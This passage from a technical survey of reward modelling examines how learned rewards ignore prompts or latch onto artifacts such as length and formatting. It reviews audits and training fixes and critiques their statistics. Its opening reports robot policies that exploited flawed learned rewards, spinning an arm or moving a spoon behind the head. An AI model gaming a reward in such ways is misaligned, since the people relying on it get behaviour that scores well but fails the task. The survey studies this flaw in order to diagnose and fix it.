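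| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | Policy's success with learned reward | Policy's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones, so the failures were not caused by the optimizer. In the reaching task, fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the policy learned to spin the arm. In the feeding task, the reward model learned to use the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. The two are equal when the spoon is in front of the face, as it was in most of the training data, but the signed distance keeps falling as the spoon moves behind the head.

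Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, where the reward model was misusing an input it needed. Missing context hurt performance even more. In a separate feeding experiment, the policy succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model could observe the food and 4% of the time when it could not.

Accuracy on held-out pairs revealed none of these faults. A map of how the learned reward changes with each input did better, showing that the reaching model rewarded speed. So did EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions. By this measure, rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward than those learned from clean labels on the training data, but farther from it on the states that the trained policies visited. However, EPIC requires the true reward function, and the map is useful only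 to someone who knows that speed should not matter.

### Reward gaps under random prompts

Language has no true reward function to use as a reference, so Mao and colleagues compared a reward model's scores for the same responses under different prompts. They first tested a released model, QRM-Llama3-8B, on two of its training datasets. For each response pair, they computed the reward gap under the pair's own prompt and under prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps under random prompts were still centered on the gaps under the original prompts.

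The responses therefore determine most of the reward gap for these pairs. This experiment alone doesn't establish Mao and colleagues' claim that the consequences for new combinations of prompt and response are "catastrophic". Even in a model that uses its prompt, a random prompt may lower both scores equally and leave the gap unchanged, as with the two soup recipes earlier.

### Splitting the reward gap

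To put a number on how much the responses contribute, Mao and colleagues split the gap into a prompt-related part $\Delta r_1$ and a prompt-free part $\Delta r_2$:

$$\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2) = \Delta r_1(x,y_1,y_2) + \Delta r_2(y_1,y_2)$$

There are infinitely many ways to do this, so they add conditions based on mutual information. These conditions concern four random preference labels, each of which is a coin flip with a certain probability of favoring the first response:

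- $W$ uses the model's win probability under the actual prompt.
- $\tilde W$ uses the model's win probability averaged over all prompts that could accompany the two responses.
- $Z$ uses the win probability implied by the prompt-related gap alone.
- $\tilde Z$ uses the win probability implied by the prompt-free gap alone.

The conditions are

$$I(Z,\tilde W)=0, \qquad I(\tilde Z,\tilde W)=I(\tilde Z,W).$$

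The first condition is that the prompt-related label carries no information about the model's average preference between the responses. The second is that the prompt-free label shares no more information with the model's actual preference than with its average preference. A useless split in which $\Delta r_1$ is always infinite and $\Delta r_2$ is always minus infinity also meets both conditions, because both labels are then constants and carry no information. Mao and colleagues therefore also require $Z$ to be as unpredictable as possible.

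They prove that the second condition holds whenever the prompt-free gap depends only on the responses. They also prove that a split is optimal if, for every response pair, the prompt-related gap favors neither response on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P(x\mid y_1,y_2)}\Big[\sigma\big(\Delta r(x,y_1,y_2)-\Delta r_2(y_1,y_2)\big)\Big]=\tfrac12$$

The conditions also allow splits in which the prompt-related gap favors the first response in some pairs and the second in others, as long as these tendencies cancel overall and are unrelated to the average preference. The conditions therefore don't require balancing every pair separately, though doing so is a natural choice.

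The left side of the equation falls steadily as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so a binary search can find the solution. Suppose the two responses are "Jupiter" and "Mars", and a reward model gives these gaps (Jupiter minus Mars) under three equally likely prompts:

- "Which planet is the largest?": 3
- "Which planet has the Great Red Spot?": 2
- "Which planet is known as the Red Planet?": -2

If scores lie between 0 and 10, the prompt-free gap must be between -10 and 10. The search subtracts the midpoint of this range from all three gaps, averages the three win probabilities, and keeps the half of the range that contains the answer.

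| Trial value | Average win probability | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | Go higher |
| 5 | 0.06 | Go lower |
| 2.5 | 0.34 | Go lower |
| 1.25 | 0.52 | Go higher |
| 1.875 | 0.44 | Go lower |

The search finds a prompt-free gap of about 1.42, which leaves prompt-related gaps of 1.58, 0.58 and -3.42. The simple average of the original gaps (3, 2 and -2) is 1. If the first gap were 300 instead of 3, the simple average would rise to 100, but the prompt-free gap would rise only to 2.07.

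This reward model scores the answers to all three questions correctly, yet its prompt-free gap is well above zero because "Jupiter" is the right answer to two of them. A nonzero prompt-free gap may just reflect which prompts the auditor included, so it is not evidence of a fault.

When Mao and colleagues can't compute probabilities, they give the original prompt a fixed weight, which matters as much as the choice of prompts. In the example, putting a weight of 0.8 on the first question and 0.1 on each of the others raises the prompt-free gap to 2.67. This shrinks the prompt-related part of the first gap from 1.58 to 0.33, although the reward model hasn't changed.

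### Planted biases

Mao and colleagues checked the split on two datasets with known flaws, both from SHP, a public preference dataset. The reward model was LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct, a language model with about 1 billion parameters.

In the first dataset, the chosen response was longer in 80% of pairs. During ordinary training, the prompt-free gap between chosen and rejected responses grew quickly for those pairs and fell for the other 20%. A model learning to reward length would show this pattern.

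In the second dataset, the preferred response could depend on the prompt. For half of the original comparisons, Mao and colleagues added a copy with the labels reversed and a sentence in the prompt that justified the reversal. For example, if annotators had preferred the longer response, the copy's prompt also asked for a response "as short as possible". A reward function that ignores the prompt can't rank the responses correctly in both versions. After ordinary training, the prompt-free gaps dominated and strongly favored the responses that annotators had originally rejected.

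The measure responded to both planted flaws. But Mao and colleagues knew what the flaws were, and colored the points in their plots by length or by type of prompt. An auditor without that knowledge would have seen large prompt-free gaps and not known whether they came from length, tone or quality.

They also tested the method on a hand-written reward function that multiplies a prompt-related score by the length of the response. No sum of two parts can describe this function exactly, but most pairs whose chosen response was shorter still had lower prompt-free gaps than the rest. The method can thus rank pairs usefully even when the gap values are wrong.

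### Training on pairs with small prompt-free gaps

Mao and colleagues use this ranking to decide which comparisons to train on. At each step, they compute the prompt-free gap between the chosen and rejected responses for each comparison in a batch. The model trains on comparisons whose gap is below a threshold, and the others go back into the dataset for a limited number of later attempts. The threshold is a moving average of the boundary between small and large gaps in recent batches. They reason that if the responses alone already produce a large gap in the right direction, more training on that comparison would mostly strengthen a preference that ignores the prompt.

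The experiments measured accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark in which the reward model has to score the better of two responses higher, across four categories (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning). On the length-biased data, the method raised average accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8%. On the data with reversed copies, it raised accuracy from 46.4% to 51.6%, close to the 52.0% of a model trained without the copies. All these figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing. RewardBench also doesn't test whether the model obeys requests for long or short answers, and such a test would have been the most direct one for the data with reversed copies.

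The gains were larger with full-size models and ordinary data. With 300,000 comparisons from a public collection, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 72% to 82% and a 7-billion-parameter model from 66% to 75%. These are averages of three training runs, with standard deviations of 1 to 3 points. Policies also improved. The length-corrected win rate for best-of-32 selection rose from 35.8% to 44.7% on AlpacaEval 2, which estimates how often a judge prefers a policy's answers to GPT-4's.

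It is less clear why the method works. Setting aside comparisons that the model already gets right by a wide margin can itself help training, whether the margin comes from the prompt or the responses. Selecting comparisons by the total reward gap would have been a useful control, but Mao and colleagues did not include it. The two selection rules become more similar as the weight on the original prompt increases, and identical when that weight is 1.

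The prompt-free gap is a measure rather than a statistical test. It has no null hypothesis or error rate, and a good model's gap need not be zero. The evidence for it is strongest when it is used as a training aid, where a rough ranking is enough. Mao and colleagues don't use the prompt-related part as a score, because the assumption that the two parts add up may be false.

They also recompute the gaps throughout training, and another experiment suggests that this is important. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the chosen response to remove surface cues such as formatting, keeps the prompt the same, and gives less weight to comparisons whose reward gap changes a lot as a result. Measuring this sensitivity only once, before training, gave 66.4% accuracy on the benchmark RM-Bench, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training. Measuring it throughout training gave 73.1%. A comparison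 that encourages the model to learn a shortcut at one stage of training may be harmless at another, so both diagnostics depend on the stage of training as well as the dataset.

### Borrowing responses from other prompts

RRM, the method of Liu and colleagues, changes the data instead of the order of training. In their causal model, both the contextual signal $S$ (how well a response serves the prompt) and the artifact $A$ (such as length) can influence the annotator's label $C$. If artifacts have no influence on the label, two conditional independences should hold:

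$$A \perp C \mid (Y_1,Y_2), \qquad A \perp C \mid S$$

The first condition holds trivially for any artifact that can be computed from the responses, such as their difference in length. Such an artifact is constant once the responses are known, and a constant is independent of everything. The condition would therefore hold even if annotators cared only about length. The second condition is the real requirement. Among comparisons with the same contextual signal, length should not predict which response wins. Nobody can observe the contextual signal, so Liu and colleagues don't test this condition but use it to design extra training data.

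For each comparison, they borrow the two responses from each of two other comparisons chosen at random. This gives six responses under the original prompt and 14 new pairs:

- In eight pairs, one response belongs to the prompt and the other is borrowed. The one that belongs wins, even if annotators had rejected it.
- In six pairs, both responses are borrowed. The label is a tie.

Suppose every chosen response in the original data contains bold type and no rejected response does. Among the eight mixed pairs, bold type appears only in the right response in two, only in the wrong response in two, and in both or neither in four. In four of the six tied pairs, only one response has bold type. A model that scores responses only by bold type would therefore do badly on the new data.

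Training on the augmented data need not remove the artifact's influence, although Liu and colleagues conclude that it does. For example, a reward model could give 0 to any off-topic response, 10 to an on-topic response without bold type, and 13 to an on-topic response with bold type. It would prefer the correct response in the original pair and in all eight mixed pairs, and give equal scores to the two responses in each of the six tied pairs. This model uses the prompt to recognize the topic, but its preference between two on-topic responses still depends only on bold type.

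Training with borrowed responses made a reward model rely less on an artifact planted in the responses. Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses and trained one reward model with borrowed responses and one without. They then added the phrase at random to between 5% and 50% of a policy's answers and used each reward model to pick the best of 8 or 64. The model trained without borrowed responses picked answers with the phrase more often. The experiment never changed a prompt, so it doesn't show how well either model uses the prompt.

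On RewardBench, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Best-of-64 answers shrank from about 3,000 characters to 1,800, and their length-corrected win rate rose from 40.5% to 62.8%. The tied pairs, which penalize artifacts most directly, seem to contribute little. Without them, the length-corrected win rate of a policy fine-tuned on the reward model's choices was 51.7% instead of 52.5%, and its score on another benchmark was slightly higher.

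Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, make independence part of the training objective. They divide the model's internal representation into two parts and compute the reward from the first part only. They train an adversary to predict preferences from the second part, and train the representation to make those predictions fail. They report that the reward is less sensitive to length and flattery, but the objective doesn't guarantee this. If length predicts the training labels, information about length helps the first part fit them and is penalized in the second, so training favors keeping it in the part that determines the reward.

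### Recovering the prompt from the response

Lu, Yang and colleagues, in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, start from the idea that one should be able to work out from a good response what the user asked. Their method, CARP, has three stages:

1. Collect 20,000 prompts with four responses each, and convert every prompt and response to a vector using a language model's internal states.
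2. Train a linear decoder to predict the prompt's vector from the response's vector. The squared prediction error is the alignment score $s$, and a lower score means that the response reveals more about its prompt.
3. Train the reward model with the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, $s_c$ and $s_r$, added to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)+k\,(s_c-s_r)\big)$$

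Here $k$ is a constant. Suppose the reward gap is 2, which gives a loss of 0.13 without the extra term. If the chosen response fits the prompt better and the extra term is -1, the loss rises to 0.31 and the comparison produces a larger update to the model. If the chosen response fits worse and the term is +1, the loss falls to 0.05. In effect, the reward model learns to score responses higher when the decoder can recover the prompt from them.

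The four responses to a prompt share its intent but differ in style, so these differences should average out when the decoder is trained. Lu and colleagues prove a version of this, assuming that style is independent of the prompt. That assumption often fails for length, since recipes are longer than trivia answers.

The decoder was tested on 300 chosen responses that a language model had rewritten to be longer or more flattering without changing the content. It gave the original a better score than the rewrite in 87.7% of cases. A decoder trained with one response per prompt did so in 79.3% of cases, and one trained on four times as many prompts reached 83.3%, so several responses to the same prompt help more than additional prompts.

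Between chosen and rejected responses, however, the decoder did no better than guessing (48.7%). Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the alignment score adds something human labels lack. But it also means that the score doesn't distinguish the better of two on-topic responses. They acknowledge that it may reward a response that is on topic but factually wrong.

The researchers also tested whether the trained reward models penalize responses that drift off topic. Each model scored two lengthened versions of a response, one of which strayed slightly from the question. The ordinary model scored the on-topic version higher 50.0% of the time, and the CARP model 64.2%. In a comparison of long and short versions with the same content, where 50% would mean no preference, the ordinary model's result was 24.6% and the CARP model's was 48.0%. The test set had about 100 responses, so each percentage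 could be off by up to 10 points. Because the researchers changed the response and not the prompt, the CARP model may have penalized incoherent text without comparing it with the question.

### Accuracy on new prompts

RewardBench consists mostly of prompts that the reward models did not see in training, so it gives some idea of whether these methods help on new prompts. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with ordinary training. The average gives the four categories equal weight. (Lu and colleagues' headline gain, from 83.2% to 86.8%, weights them by the number of comparisons.)

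| Method and experiment | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM, Liu and colleagues | -1.3 | +14.0 | +5.4 | -4.0 | +3.5 |
| RRM, repeated by Mao and colleagues | +2 | +6 | +8 | +4 | +5 |
| RRM, repeated by Lu and colleagues | +0.8 | +4.6 | -8.8 | +8.5 | +1.3 |
| Small prompt-free gaps first, Mao and colleagues | +3 | +9 | +14 | +11 | +10 |
| CARP, Lu and colleagues | -1.7 | +5.5 | -1.5 | +7.0 | +2.3 |

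Every average is higher, but only the Chat Hard category improved in all five experiments. This category includes responses that answer a slightly different instruction, so better use of the prompt should help there. Less reliance on length and style should help too, and these results can't separate the two explanations.

The effects on Safety and Reasoning vary even for a single method. RRM improved Safety and hurt Reasoning in the first experiment, but did the opposite when Lu and colleagues repeated it. They used a tenth as many original comparisons and a reward model that scores each response separately, whereas the model in the first experiment took both responses together as input.

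The Safety results also show that stronger dependence on the prompt can make a reward model worse. When a user makes a harmful request, a refusal contains less information about the prompt than a harmful answer does, so CARP tends to favor the harmful answer. Lu and colleagues switched off the extra term for the most extreme 7% of comparisons, but their smaller model still lost 4.2 points on Safety.

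### Training on responses alone

One can also train the reward model without the prompt and measure how much accuracy it loses. Dai, Shen and Pan apply the same idea when they compare networks trained with and without a feature.

Few researchers have published this comparison for rewards. One example is *Increasing the Difficulty of Automatically Generated Questions via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which trains a reward model to judge which of two reading-comprehension questions is harder. The context is the passage the questions are about. The model reached 63.7% accuracy without the passage and 70.7% with it, so about two thirds of the improvement over guessing was available from the questions alone.

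*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) removes the images when training reward models that judge text about images. The models learned shortcuts from the text that gave high accuracy on data from the same source but did not carry over to other data. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) removes part of the response instead of the context. Reward models trained on only the first 40% or 50% of each response were about as accurate on RewardBench as models trained on full responses, and training on only the first 25% reduced accuracy only slightly.

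A small difference in accuracy between reward models trained with and without the prompt reflects the data. Suppose that in 95% of comparisons one response is better under any plausible prompt, and that in the other 5% the better response depends on the prompt, with either equally likely to win. The best possible accuracy would then be 97.5% without the prompt and 100% with it. Training on such labels does little to teach a reward model to use the prompt.

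For the best possible predictors, the difference in average loss is exactly the conditional mutual information between label and prompt, given the responses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{responses only}}-\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = I(C, X \mid Y_1,Y_2)$$

In the example, this is 5% of $\ln 2$, or about 0.035.

A small difference in accuracy between the full model and a response-only model doesn't show that the full model ignores its prompt. If the longer response is always the correct one, a model that checks each answer against the question and a model that counts words will have the same accuracy. A large difference is more informative, because a full model that is more accurate than any function of the responses alone could be must be using the prompt. But a trained response-only model gives only a lower limit on what such functions can achieve, and a better one might match the full model's accuracy.

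A response-only model may also succeed by inferring the prompt from the response. CARP's decoder recovers information about the prompt from the response, and *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) has a language model infer the most likely instruction. For example, a scorer that sees only a lentil soup recipe can infer that the prompt asked for one and score the recipe accordingly. High accuracy without the prompt can therefore come from scoring responses against an inferred prompt as well as from shortcuts.

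Mao and colleagues' reversed copies avoid this ambiguity. Each pair of responses appears under two prompts with opposite labels, so a model that sees only the responses can't do better than 50%. If a full model scores significantly above 50% on held-out pairs of this kind, it is using the prompt.

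## Prompt-substitution audits of released reward models

Anyone who can run a reward model can replace the prompt and rescore the same responses, without knowing how the developers trained the model. Researchers have done this with dozens of released models, and their results seem to conflict. In some experiments the prompt hardly matters, while in others a wrong prompt lowers nearly every score.

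### Removing the question from mathematics problems

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, audited four reward models that score worked solutions to mathematics problems. Such models learn from solutions labeled correct or incorrect, and the score estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Three are process reward models, which score every step, and the audit used the score of the last step. The fourth is an outcome reward model, which gives one score to the whole solution.

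The audit changed the question in three ways: removing it, swapping it with the question of another problem, and replacing its numbers with random ones. It also shortened the solution by cutting the first half of the steps, the last half, or everything except the final answer. Xu and colleagues used three measures:

- the absolute change in score, with 32 solutions per question
- the rank correlation between the scores of a question's solutions before and after the change
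- the accuracy of best-of-N selection when the reward model sees the changed input

Removing the question generally changed the scores least, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. Changing the numbers in the question affected scores more than substituting a completely different question, especially on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Removing only the question also changed the ranking of solutions least. Xu and colleagues measured how new numbers affected scores, but not how they affected rankings.

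The table shows best-of-N accuracy in percent, averaged over four sets of problems. Qwen and Llama are the language models that wrote the solutions.

| Input to the reward model | Qwen, 1.5B process model, best of 16 | Llama, 8B outcome model, best of 8 | Llama, 8B process model, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution without question | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
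| Solution with wrong question | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |
| First half of solution missing | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Last half of solution missing | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| No reward model | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |

In the Qwen column, removing the question lowers accuracy by 0.4 points, about a fifth of the 2.1 points the reward model adds. These differences are too small to measure well. On MATH500, one of the four sets, accuracy was 0.6 points higher without the question, which is 3 problems out of 500. The Llama columns are more informative because the reward models add much more there. Without the question, they keep 71% and 77% of their benefit.

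If a reward model's scores didn't depend on the question, it would choose the same solution whether the question was right, wrong or missing. With the wrong question, both Llama reward models did slightly worse than no reward model, so the question affects their scores. But Xu and colleagues don't specify whether all the candidate solutions to a problem got the same wrong question. If each got a different one, score shifts that depend only on the prompt could alone scramble the ranking, even in a model whose preferences between solutions never depend on the question.

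Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is consistent, without understanding the problem. But for an audit of whether models ignore context, the result with new numbers is reassuring. If the question changes from 12 eggs to 17, a correct solution for 12 eggs becomes wrong, and its score should fall. A model can't detect that mismatch without using the question. The absolute change doesn't show whether the score fell or rose, so the experiment would be stronger if it also included a correct solution to the new question.

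### Solutions that restate their questions

Removing the question may barely lower a reward model's accuracy, because a worked solution usually contains most of the question's information. An invented example is, "Each of the 3 boxes holds 12 eggs, so there are 3 × 12 = 36 eggs. Ana breaks 4, which leaves 32." Anyone reading this can guess the question and check the arithmetic. A reward model that carefully compares solutions with questions could therefore still pick good solutions when the question is missing. It would fail mainly on solutions whose only mistake is misreading the question.

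This explanation fits the results about as well as Xu and colleagues' own. A wrong question should do more damage than a missing one because it contradicts the solution. Scores changed most for final answers alone, which do not restate the question.

An auditor could separate the two explanations by removing both the question and the steps that restate it. If restatement protects the scores, removing the question should change them much more once those steps are gone. Xu and colleagues removed questions and opening steps separately but not together. A more direct test would pair the real question with a flawless solution to a slightly different one. A model that scores only internal coherence would still give that solution a high score.

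### Wrong prompts for general-purpose reward models

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried a wider range of substitutions on reward models for general assistants. Their core group was six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They tested mainly on the HelpSteer2 validation set, which has 519 prompts with two responses each and human ratings of helpfulness.

| Condition | What the reward model scores | Result for the six models |
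|---|---|---|
| Original | Each response under its own prompt | Baseline |
| Random prompt | Each response under four other prompts | Drop of 1.09 to 3.65 |
| Length-matched prompt | The same, with prompts within 10% of the original length | Drop of 1.06 to 3.65 |
| Nearest prompt | Each response under the four most similar prompts, by shared words or by embedding | Drop of 1.16 to 3.38 |
| Related task | Each response under three related prompts that ask for something else | Drop of 1.08 to 2.55 |
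| Paraphrase | Each response under three rewordings of its prompt | Average absolute change of 0.12 to 0.23 |
| Generic prompt | Each response under one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." | Variance share of 0.44 to 0.59 |
| Prompt only | Each prompt with the same polite non-answer | Correlation of -0.30 to 0.40 with the prompt's average score |

The drops are measured in standard deviations of the original scores, so converting them to win probabilities requires knowing each model's scale. The standard deviation also includes differences between prompts, so prompt-specific offsets that increase those differences make the same drop in reward look smaller.

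For most of the models, scores fell more when the new prompt fit the response worse. Paraphrases changed the scores little, related tasks lowered them considerably, and random prompts lowered them most. The reward model from the Tulu 3 project was an exception, with scores dropping by about 1.1 whether the new prompt was related or random. In a separate test on up to 199 prompts, substitutes that asked only part of the original question, or added to it, lowered the average score by 0.67 to 1.29.

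A pure prompt offset can't explain the average drop under random prompts. If a reward model has the form $h(y) + c(x)$, moving a response from prompt $x$ to prompt $x'$ lowers its score by $c(x) - c(x')$. Over random substitutions within one dataset, this difference averages about zero, because each prompt is equally likely to be the original or the substitute. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's results with a fixed reply support this. When they compared the original prompt with four random ones, the fixed reply scored highest under the original 19% to 21% of the time, where chance is 20%. Real responses scored highest under their original prompt 88% to 99% of the time.

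The argument doesn't extend to the related tasks, because a language model wrote those prompts and their offsets may differ systematically from those of the original prompts. In two of the six models, the fixed reply scored highest under the original prompt 43% and 47% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Part of these two models' drop on related tasks may therefore come from offsets.

Small details of the input format can also change the result. Most of these models expect a special marker at the end of the response. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski left it out, the random-prompt drop for one model, URM, fell from 3.25 to 0.28. An auditor who accidentally omitted the marker would conclude that URM hardly uses its prompt.

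Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed all but the last user message from the prompts of 163 conversations and rescored the final responses. The average absolute change in score ranged from 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations across 17 released scorers, so earlier messages affect the scores.

### Why scores cluster by prompt

The between-prompt variance share is the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from differences between prompts rather than between responses to the same prompt. Suppose two responses to one prompt score 5 and 3, and two responses to another score 1 and -1. The prompt averages are 4 and 0, so the variance between prompts is 4. The variance within each prompt is 1, so the share is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%.

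On HelpSteer2, the share is between 0.34 and 0.64 for the six models and -0.01 for the human ratings. The estimate corrects for chance, so it can fall slightly below zero. The models tended to give similar scores to responses to the same prompt, while people rated some of them high and others low.

When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with the same instruction, the between-prompt share was still between 0.44 and 0.59. Under a fixed instruction, any prompt offset is the same for all responses and can't create differences between groups, so this clustering must come from the responses. Two answers to one prompt usually share a topic, a language, a format and a level of difficulty, and a reward model whose score depends on any of these will score them alike. The between-prompt share can therefore be large even for a model whose scores don't depend on the prompt.

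Length explains little of the clustering, since adjusting for it lowered the shares by at most 0.05. Predictors that used embeddings and other response features explained somewhat more, but substantial clustering remained.

The prompt can affect scores even when the share barely changes after the substitution. For one of the Skywork models, a widely used family of reward models, the share was 0.45 with the real prompts and 0.44 with the fixed instruction, but the correlation between the prompts' average scores in the two conditions was only 0.13. Scores clustered about as much in both conditions, but different groups of responses got the high scores. For the Tulu model, the correlation was 0.81, so its averages depended much more on the responses alone.

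The human share differs between datasets, so about zero isn't a universal standard. On the older HelpSteer dataset, the share was 0.26 for human ratings and between 0.45 and 0.65 for 18 released scorers. Only one person rated each HelpSteer response, and correcting for that noise raises the human share to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable the ratings are. The two datasets have different responses, raters and rating procedures, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski can't tell which of these causes the difference.

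### Why these numbers don't identify the better scorer

A larger drop under wrong prompts and a variance share closer to the human one do not reliably indicate a better reward model. The share depends on the prompt offset, which does not affect preferences within a prompt, and on the scale of the scores. For example, replacing every score $s$ with $e^s$ preserves the order of all responses, and therefore every selection based on that order, but changes the share.

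Some of the variation in scores between prompts is useful, too. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated each prompt's average score from separately generated responses and subtracted it, which doesn't affect rankings within a prompt. They then selected the top 30% of all HelpSteer responses by adjusted score. For all six models, these responses were less helpful than those selected by the original scores, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

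In a comparison of nine scorers on the same task, the scorer with the largest wrong-prompt drop and the one with the lowest share each selected worse responses than the best scorer, by 0.04 to 0.09 points.

A training experiment is clearer because the models differ in only one respect. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on human ratings, once with the correct average rating for each training pair and once with those averages shuffled between pairs. The models with shuffled averages look better by both diagnostics, with a slightly larger wrong-prompt drop (2.91 against 2.75) and a share closer to the human one (0.20 against 0.33). But the responses they selected had a lower average rating (3.14 against 3.22).

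### Large drops and stable reward gaps

The large drops under wrong prompts are compatible with the experiment by Mao and colleagues, in which reward gaps under random prompts stayed centered on the original gaps. A reward model can give both responses lower scores for being off topic while keeping the gap between them, as with the two soup recipes earlier.

The double difference makes the relation exact. Let $\Delta(y) = r(x,y) - r(x',y)$ be the drop in the score of response $y$ when prompt $x'$ replaces prompt $x$. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ both belong to $x$, the change in their reward gap is

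$$D = \Delta(y_1) - \Delta(y_2)$$

This is what Mao and colleagues examined. If $y$ belongs to $x$ but $y'$ belongs to $x'$, then $-\Delta(y')$ is the drop that $y'$ suffers when it moves from its own prompt to $x$, and

$$D = \Delta(y) + \big(-\Delta(y')\big)$$

is the sum of two wrong-prompt drops. So one audit measures the difference between two drops and the other measures their average size. Two drops of 8 have a difference of 0 and an average of 8.

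Although there is no contradiction in principle, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's data suggest that the order of responses is not simply preserved under random prompts. They calculated how much a model's score rises with the human rating among responses to the same prompt. On HelpSteer2, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a score 0.27 to 0.53 standard deviations higher under the original prompts, but only 0.06 to 0.23 higher under random ones. On HelpSteer, the range was 0.34 to 0.54 under the original prompts and -0.22 to 0.26 under random ones, where the relation was negative for three of the six models.

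Changing the scale of the scores can't turn a positive relation into a negative one, so in those three models the gap between better and worse responses reversed on average. A plausible reason is that a better answer is often more specific to its question, which makes it more obviously wrong for another.

Mao and colleagues tested a different reward model, on pairs from its own training data, so their finding may hold for that model but not for these three. Of the three, the Tulu model comes closest to their description. On HelpSteer2, its scores dropped the least when random prompts replaced the original ones, and their relation with human ratings fell only from 0.30 to 0.23.

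### Testing insensitivity to irrelevant changes

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, bring formal hypothesis tests to audits of released models. Their question is whether a change that should not matter makes a reward model less confident in the better response. Confidence here is the Bradley-Terry win probability of the response that the benchmark lists as better. For each kind of change, the procedure is:

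1. Compute the confidence for each of $N$ comparisons before and after the change, and subtract to get the loss of confidence $d_i$.
2. Calculate the paired t-statistic, which is the average loss divided by its standard error.
3. Give each $d_i$ a random sign and recalculate the statistic. Repeat this $B$ times.
4. Compute the p-value from the rank of the original statistic among these values, as in other permutation tests.
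5. Report the effect size, which is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses (Cohen's $d$ for paired data).

With 200 comparisons, an average loss of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.20, the effect size is 0.2 and the t-statistic is 2.8, which gives a p-value of about 0.002.

Flipping signs is appropriate if, under the null hypothesis, the two confidence values in each pair are interchangeable. Zang and colleagues state a weaker null, that confidence has the same overall distribution before and after. Suppose the confidence values 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 are equally common, and the change turns 0.6 into 0.7, 0.7 into 0.8, and 0.8 into 0.6. The overall distribution stays the same, but the losses in confidence are -0.1, -0.1 and 0.2, which are not symmetric around zero. This asymmetry matters little in large samples, because the t-statistic mainly detects a nonzero average.

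The audit covers ten changes, five to the prompt and five to the responses. The prompt changes are emphasis marks, extra spaces around punctuation, a random username, a random web link and typing errors. The response changes are synonyms, a longer version, Markdown formatting, translation, and translation combined with longer, formatted text.

Ten tests at the 5% level would often produce a false alarm, so Zang and colleagues use a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the rejections. The standard procedure sorts the ten p-values and compares the smallest with 0.005, the next with 0.010, and so on up to 0.050. It finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold, then rejects the null hypothesis for that test and for every test with a smaller p-value. If the three smallest are 0.001, 0.012 and 0.014 and the rest are above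 0.1, it rejects three hypotheses, because 0.014 is below the third threshold, 0.015. Zang and colleagues' version divides each threshold by an estimated probability that the null is true, which makes it easier to reject hypotheses in a group where real effects seem common.

They tested 26 reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark with chat, mathematics, code and safety questions. In chat, confidence fell significantly for 22 of the 26 models under at least one change, according to their results table (the text says 80.7%, which would be 21). Translation affected 22 models, with a largest effect size of 0.74, and synonyms affected 20. Changes to the prompt did less harm, though a meaningless web link affected 13 models and emphasis marks affected 2. Models were much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

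These tests mostly measure whether a reward model is insensitive to irrelevant changes. A model that ignored its prompt would pass all five prompt tests, because changing the prompt would never change its confidence. If adding a web link to the prompt does change the model's confidence, that failure is evidence that the model uses the prompt. An audit for ignored context also needs changes that should alter the preference.

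The test is also one-sided, so it doesn't count a rise in confidence as a fault, even when an irrelevant change causes it. For one Skywork model, Markdown formatting had an effect size of -0.49, meaning that the model's confidence rose substantially.

Zang and colleagues define a tolerance $m$ as the largest acceptable drop in average confidence, but their decision rule compares $m$ with the standardized effect size, which is the average loss divided by the standard deviation of the losses. If the tolerance is 0.05, an average loss of 0.01 is acceptable by the definition. But if the losses have a standard deviation of 0.02, the effect size is 0.5 and the rule rejects the model. This mismatch always makes the rule stricter than the definition. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation of the losses is at most about 1, and dividing a positive average loss by it gives a larger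 number. The p-value also comes from a test for a loss above zero, not for one above the tolerance.

Zang and colleagues also chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk, and used each to train one policy on ordinary data and another on data with the same kinds of changes. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the policy trained on changed data less often when the reward model's risk was higher (rank correlation -0.88). The change in the reward models' accuracy was a much weaker predictor of this preference (-0.26). Ten models are a small sample, and choosing them from the two extremes tends to inflate a correlation.

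### A worked audit

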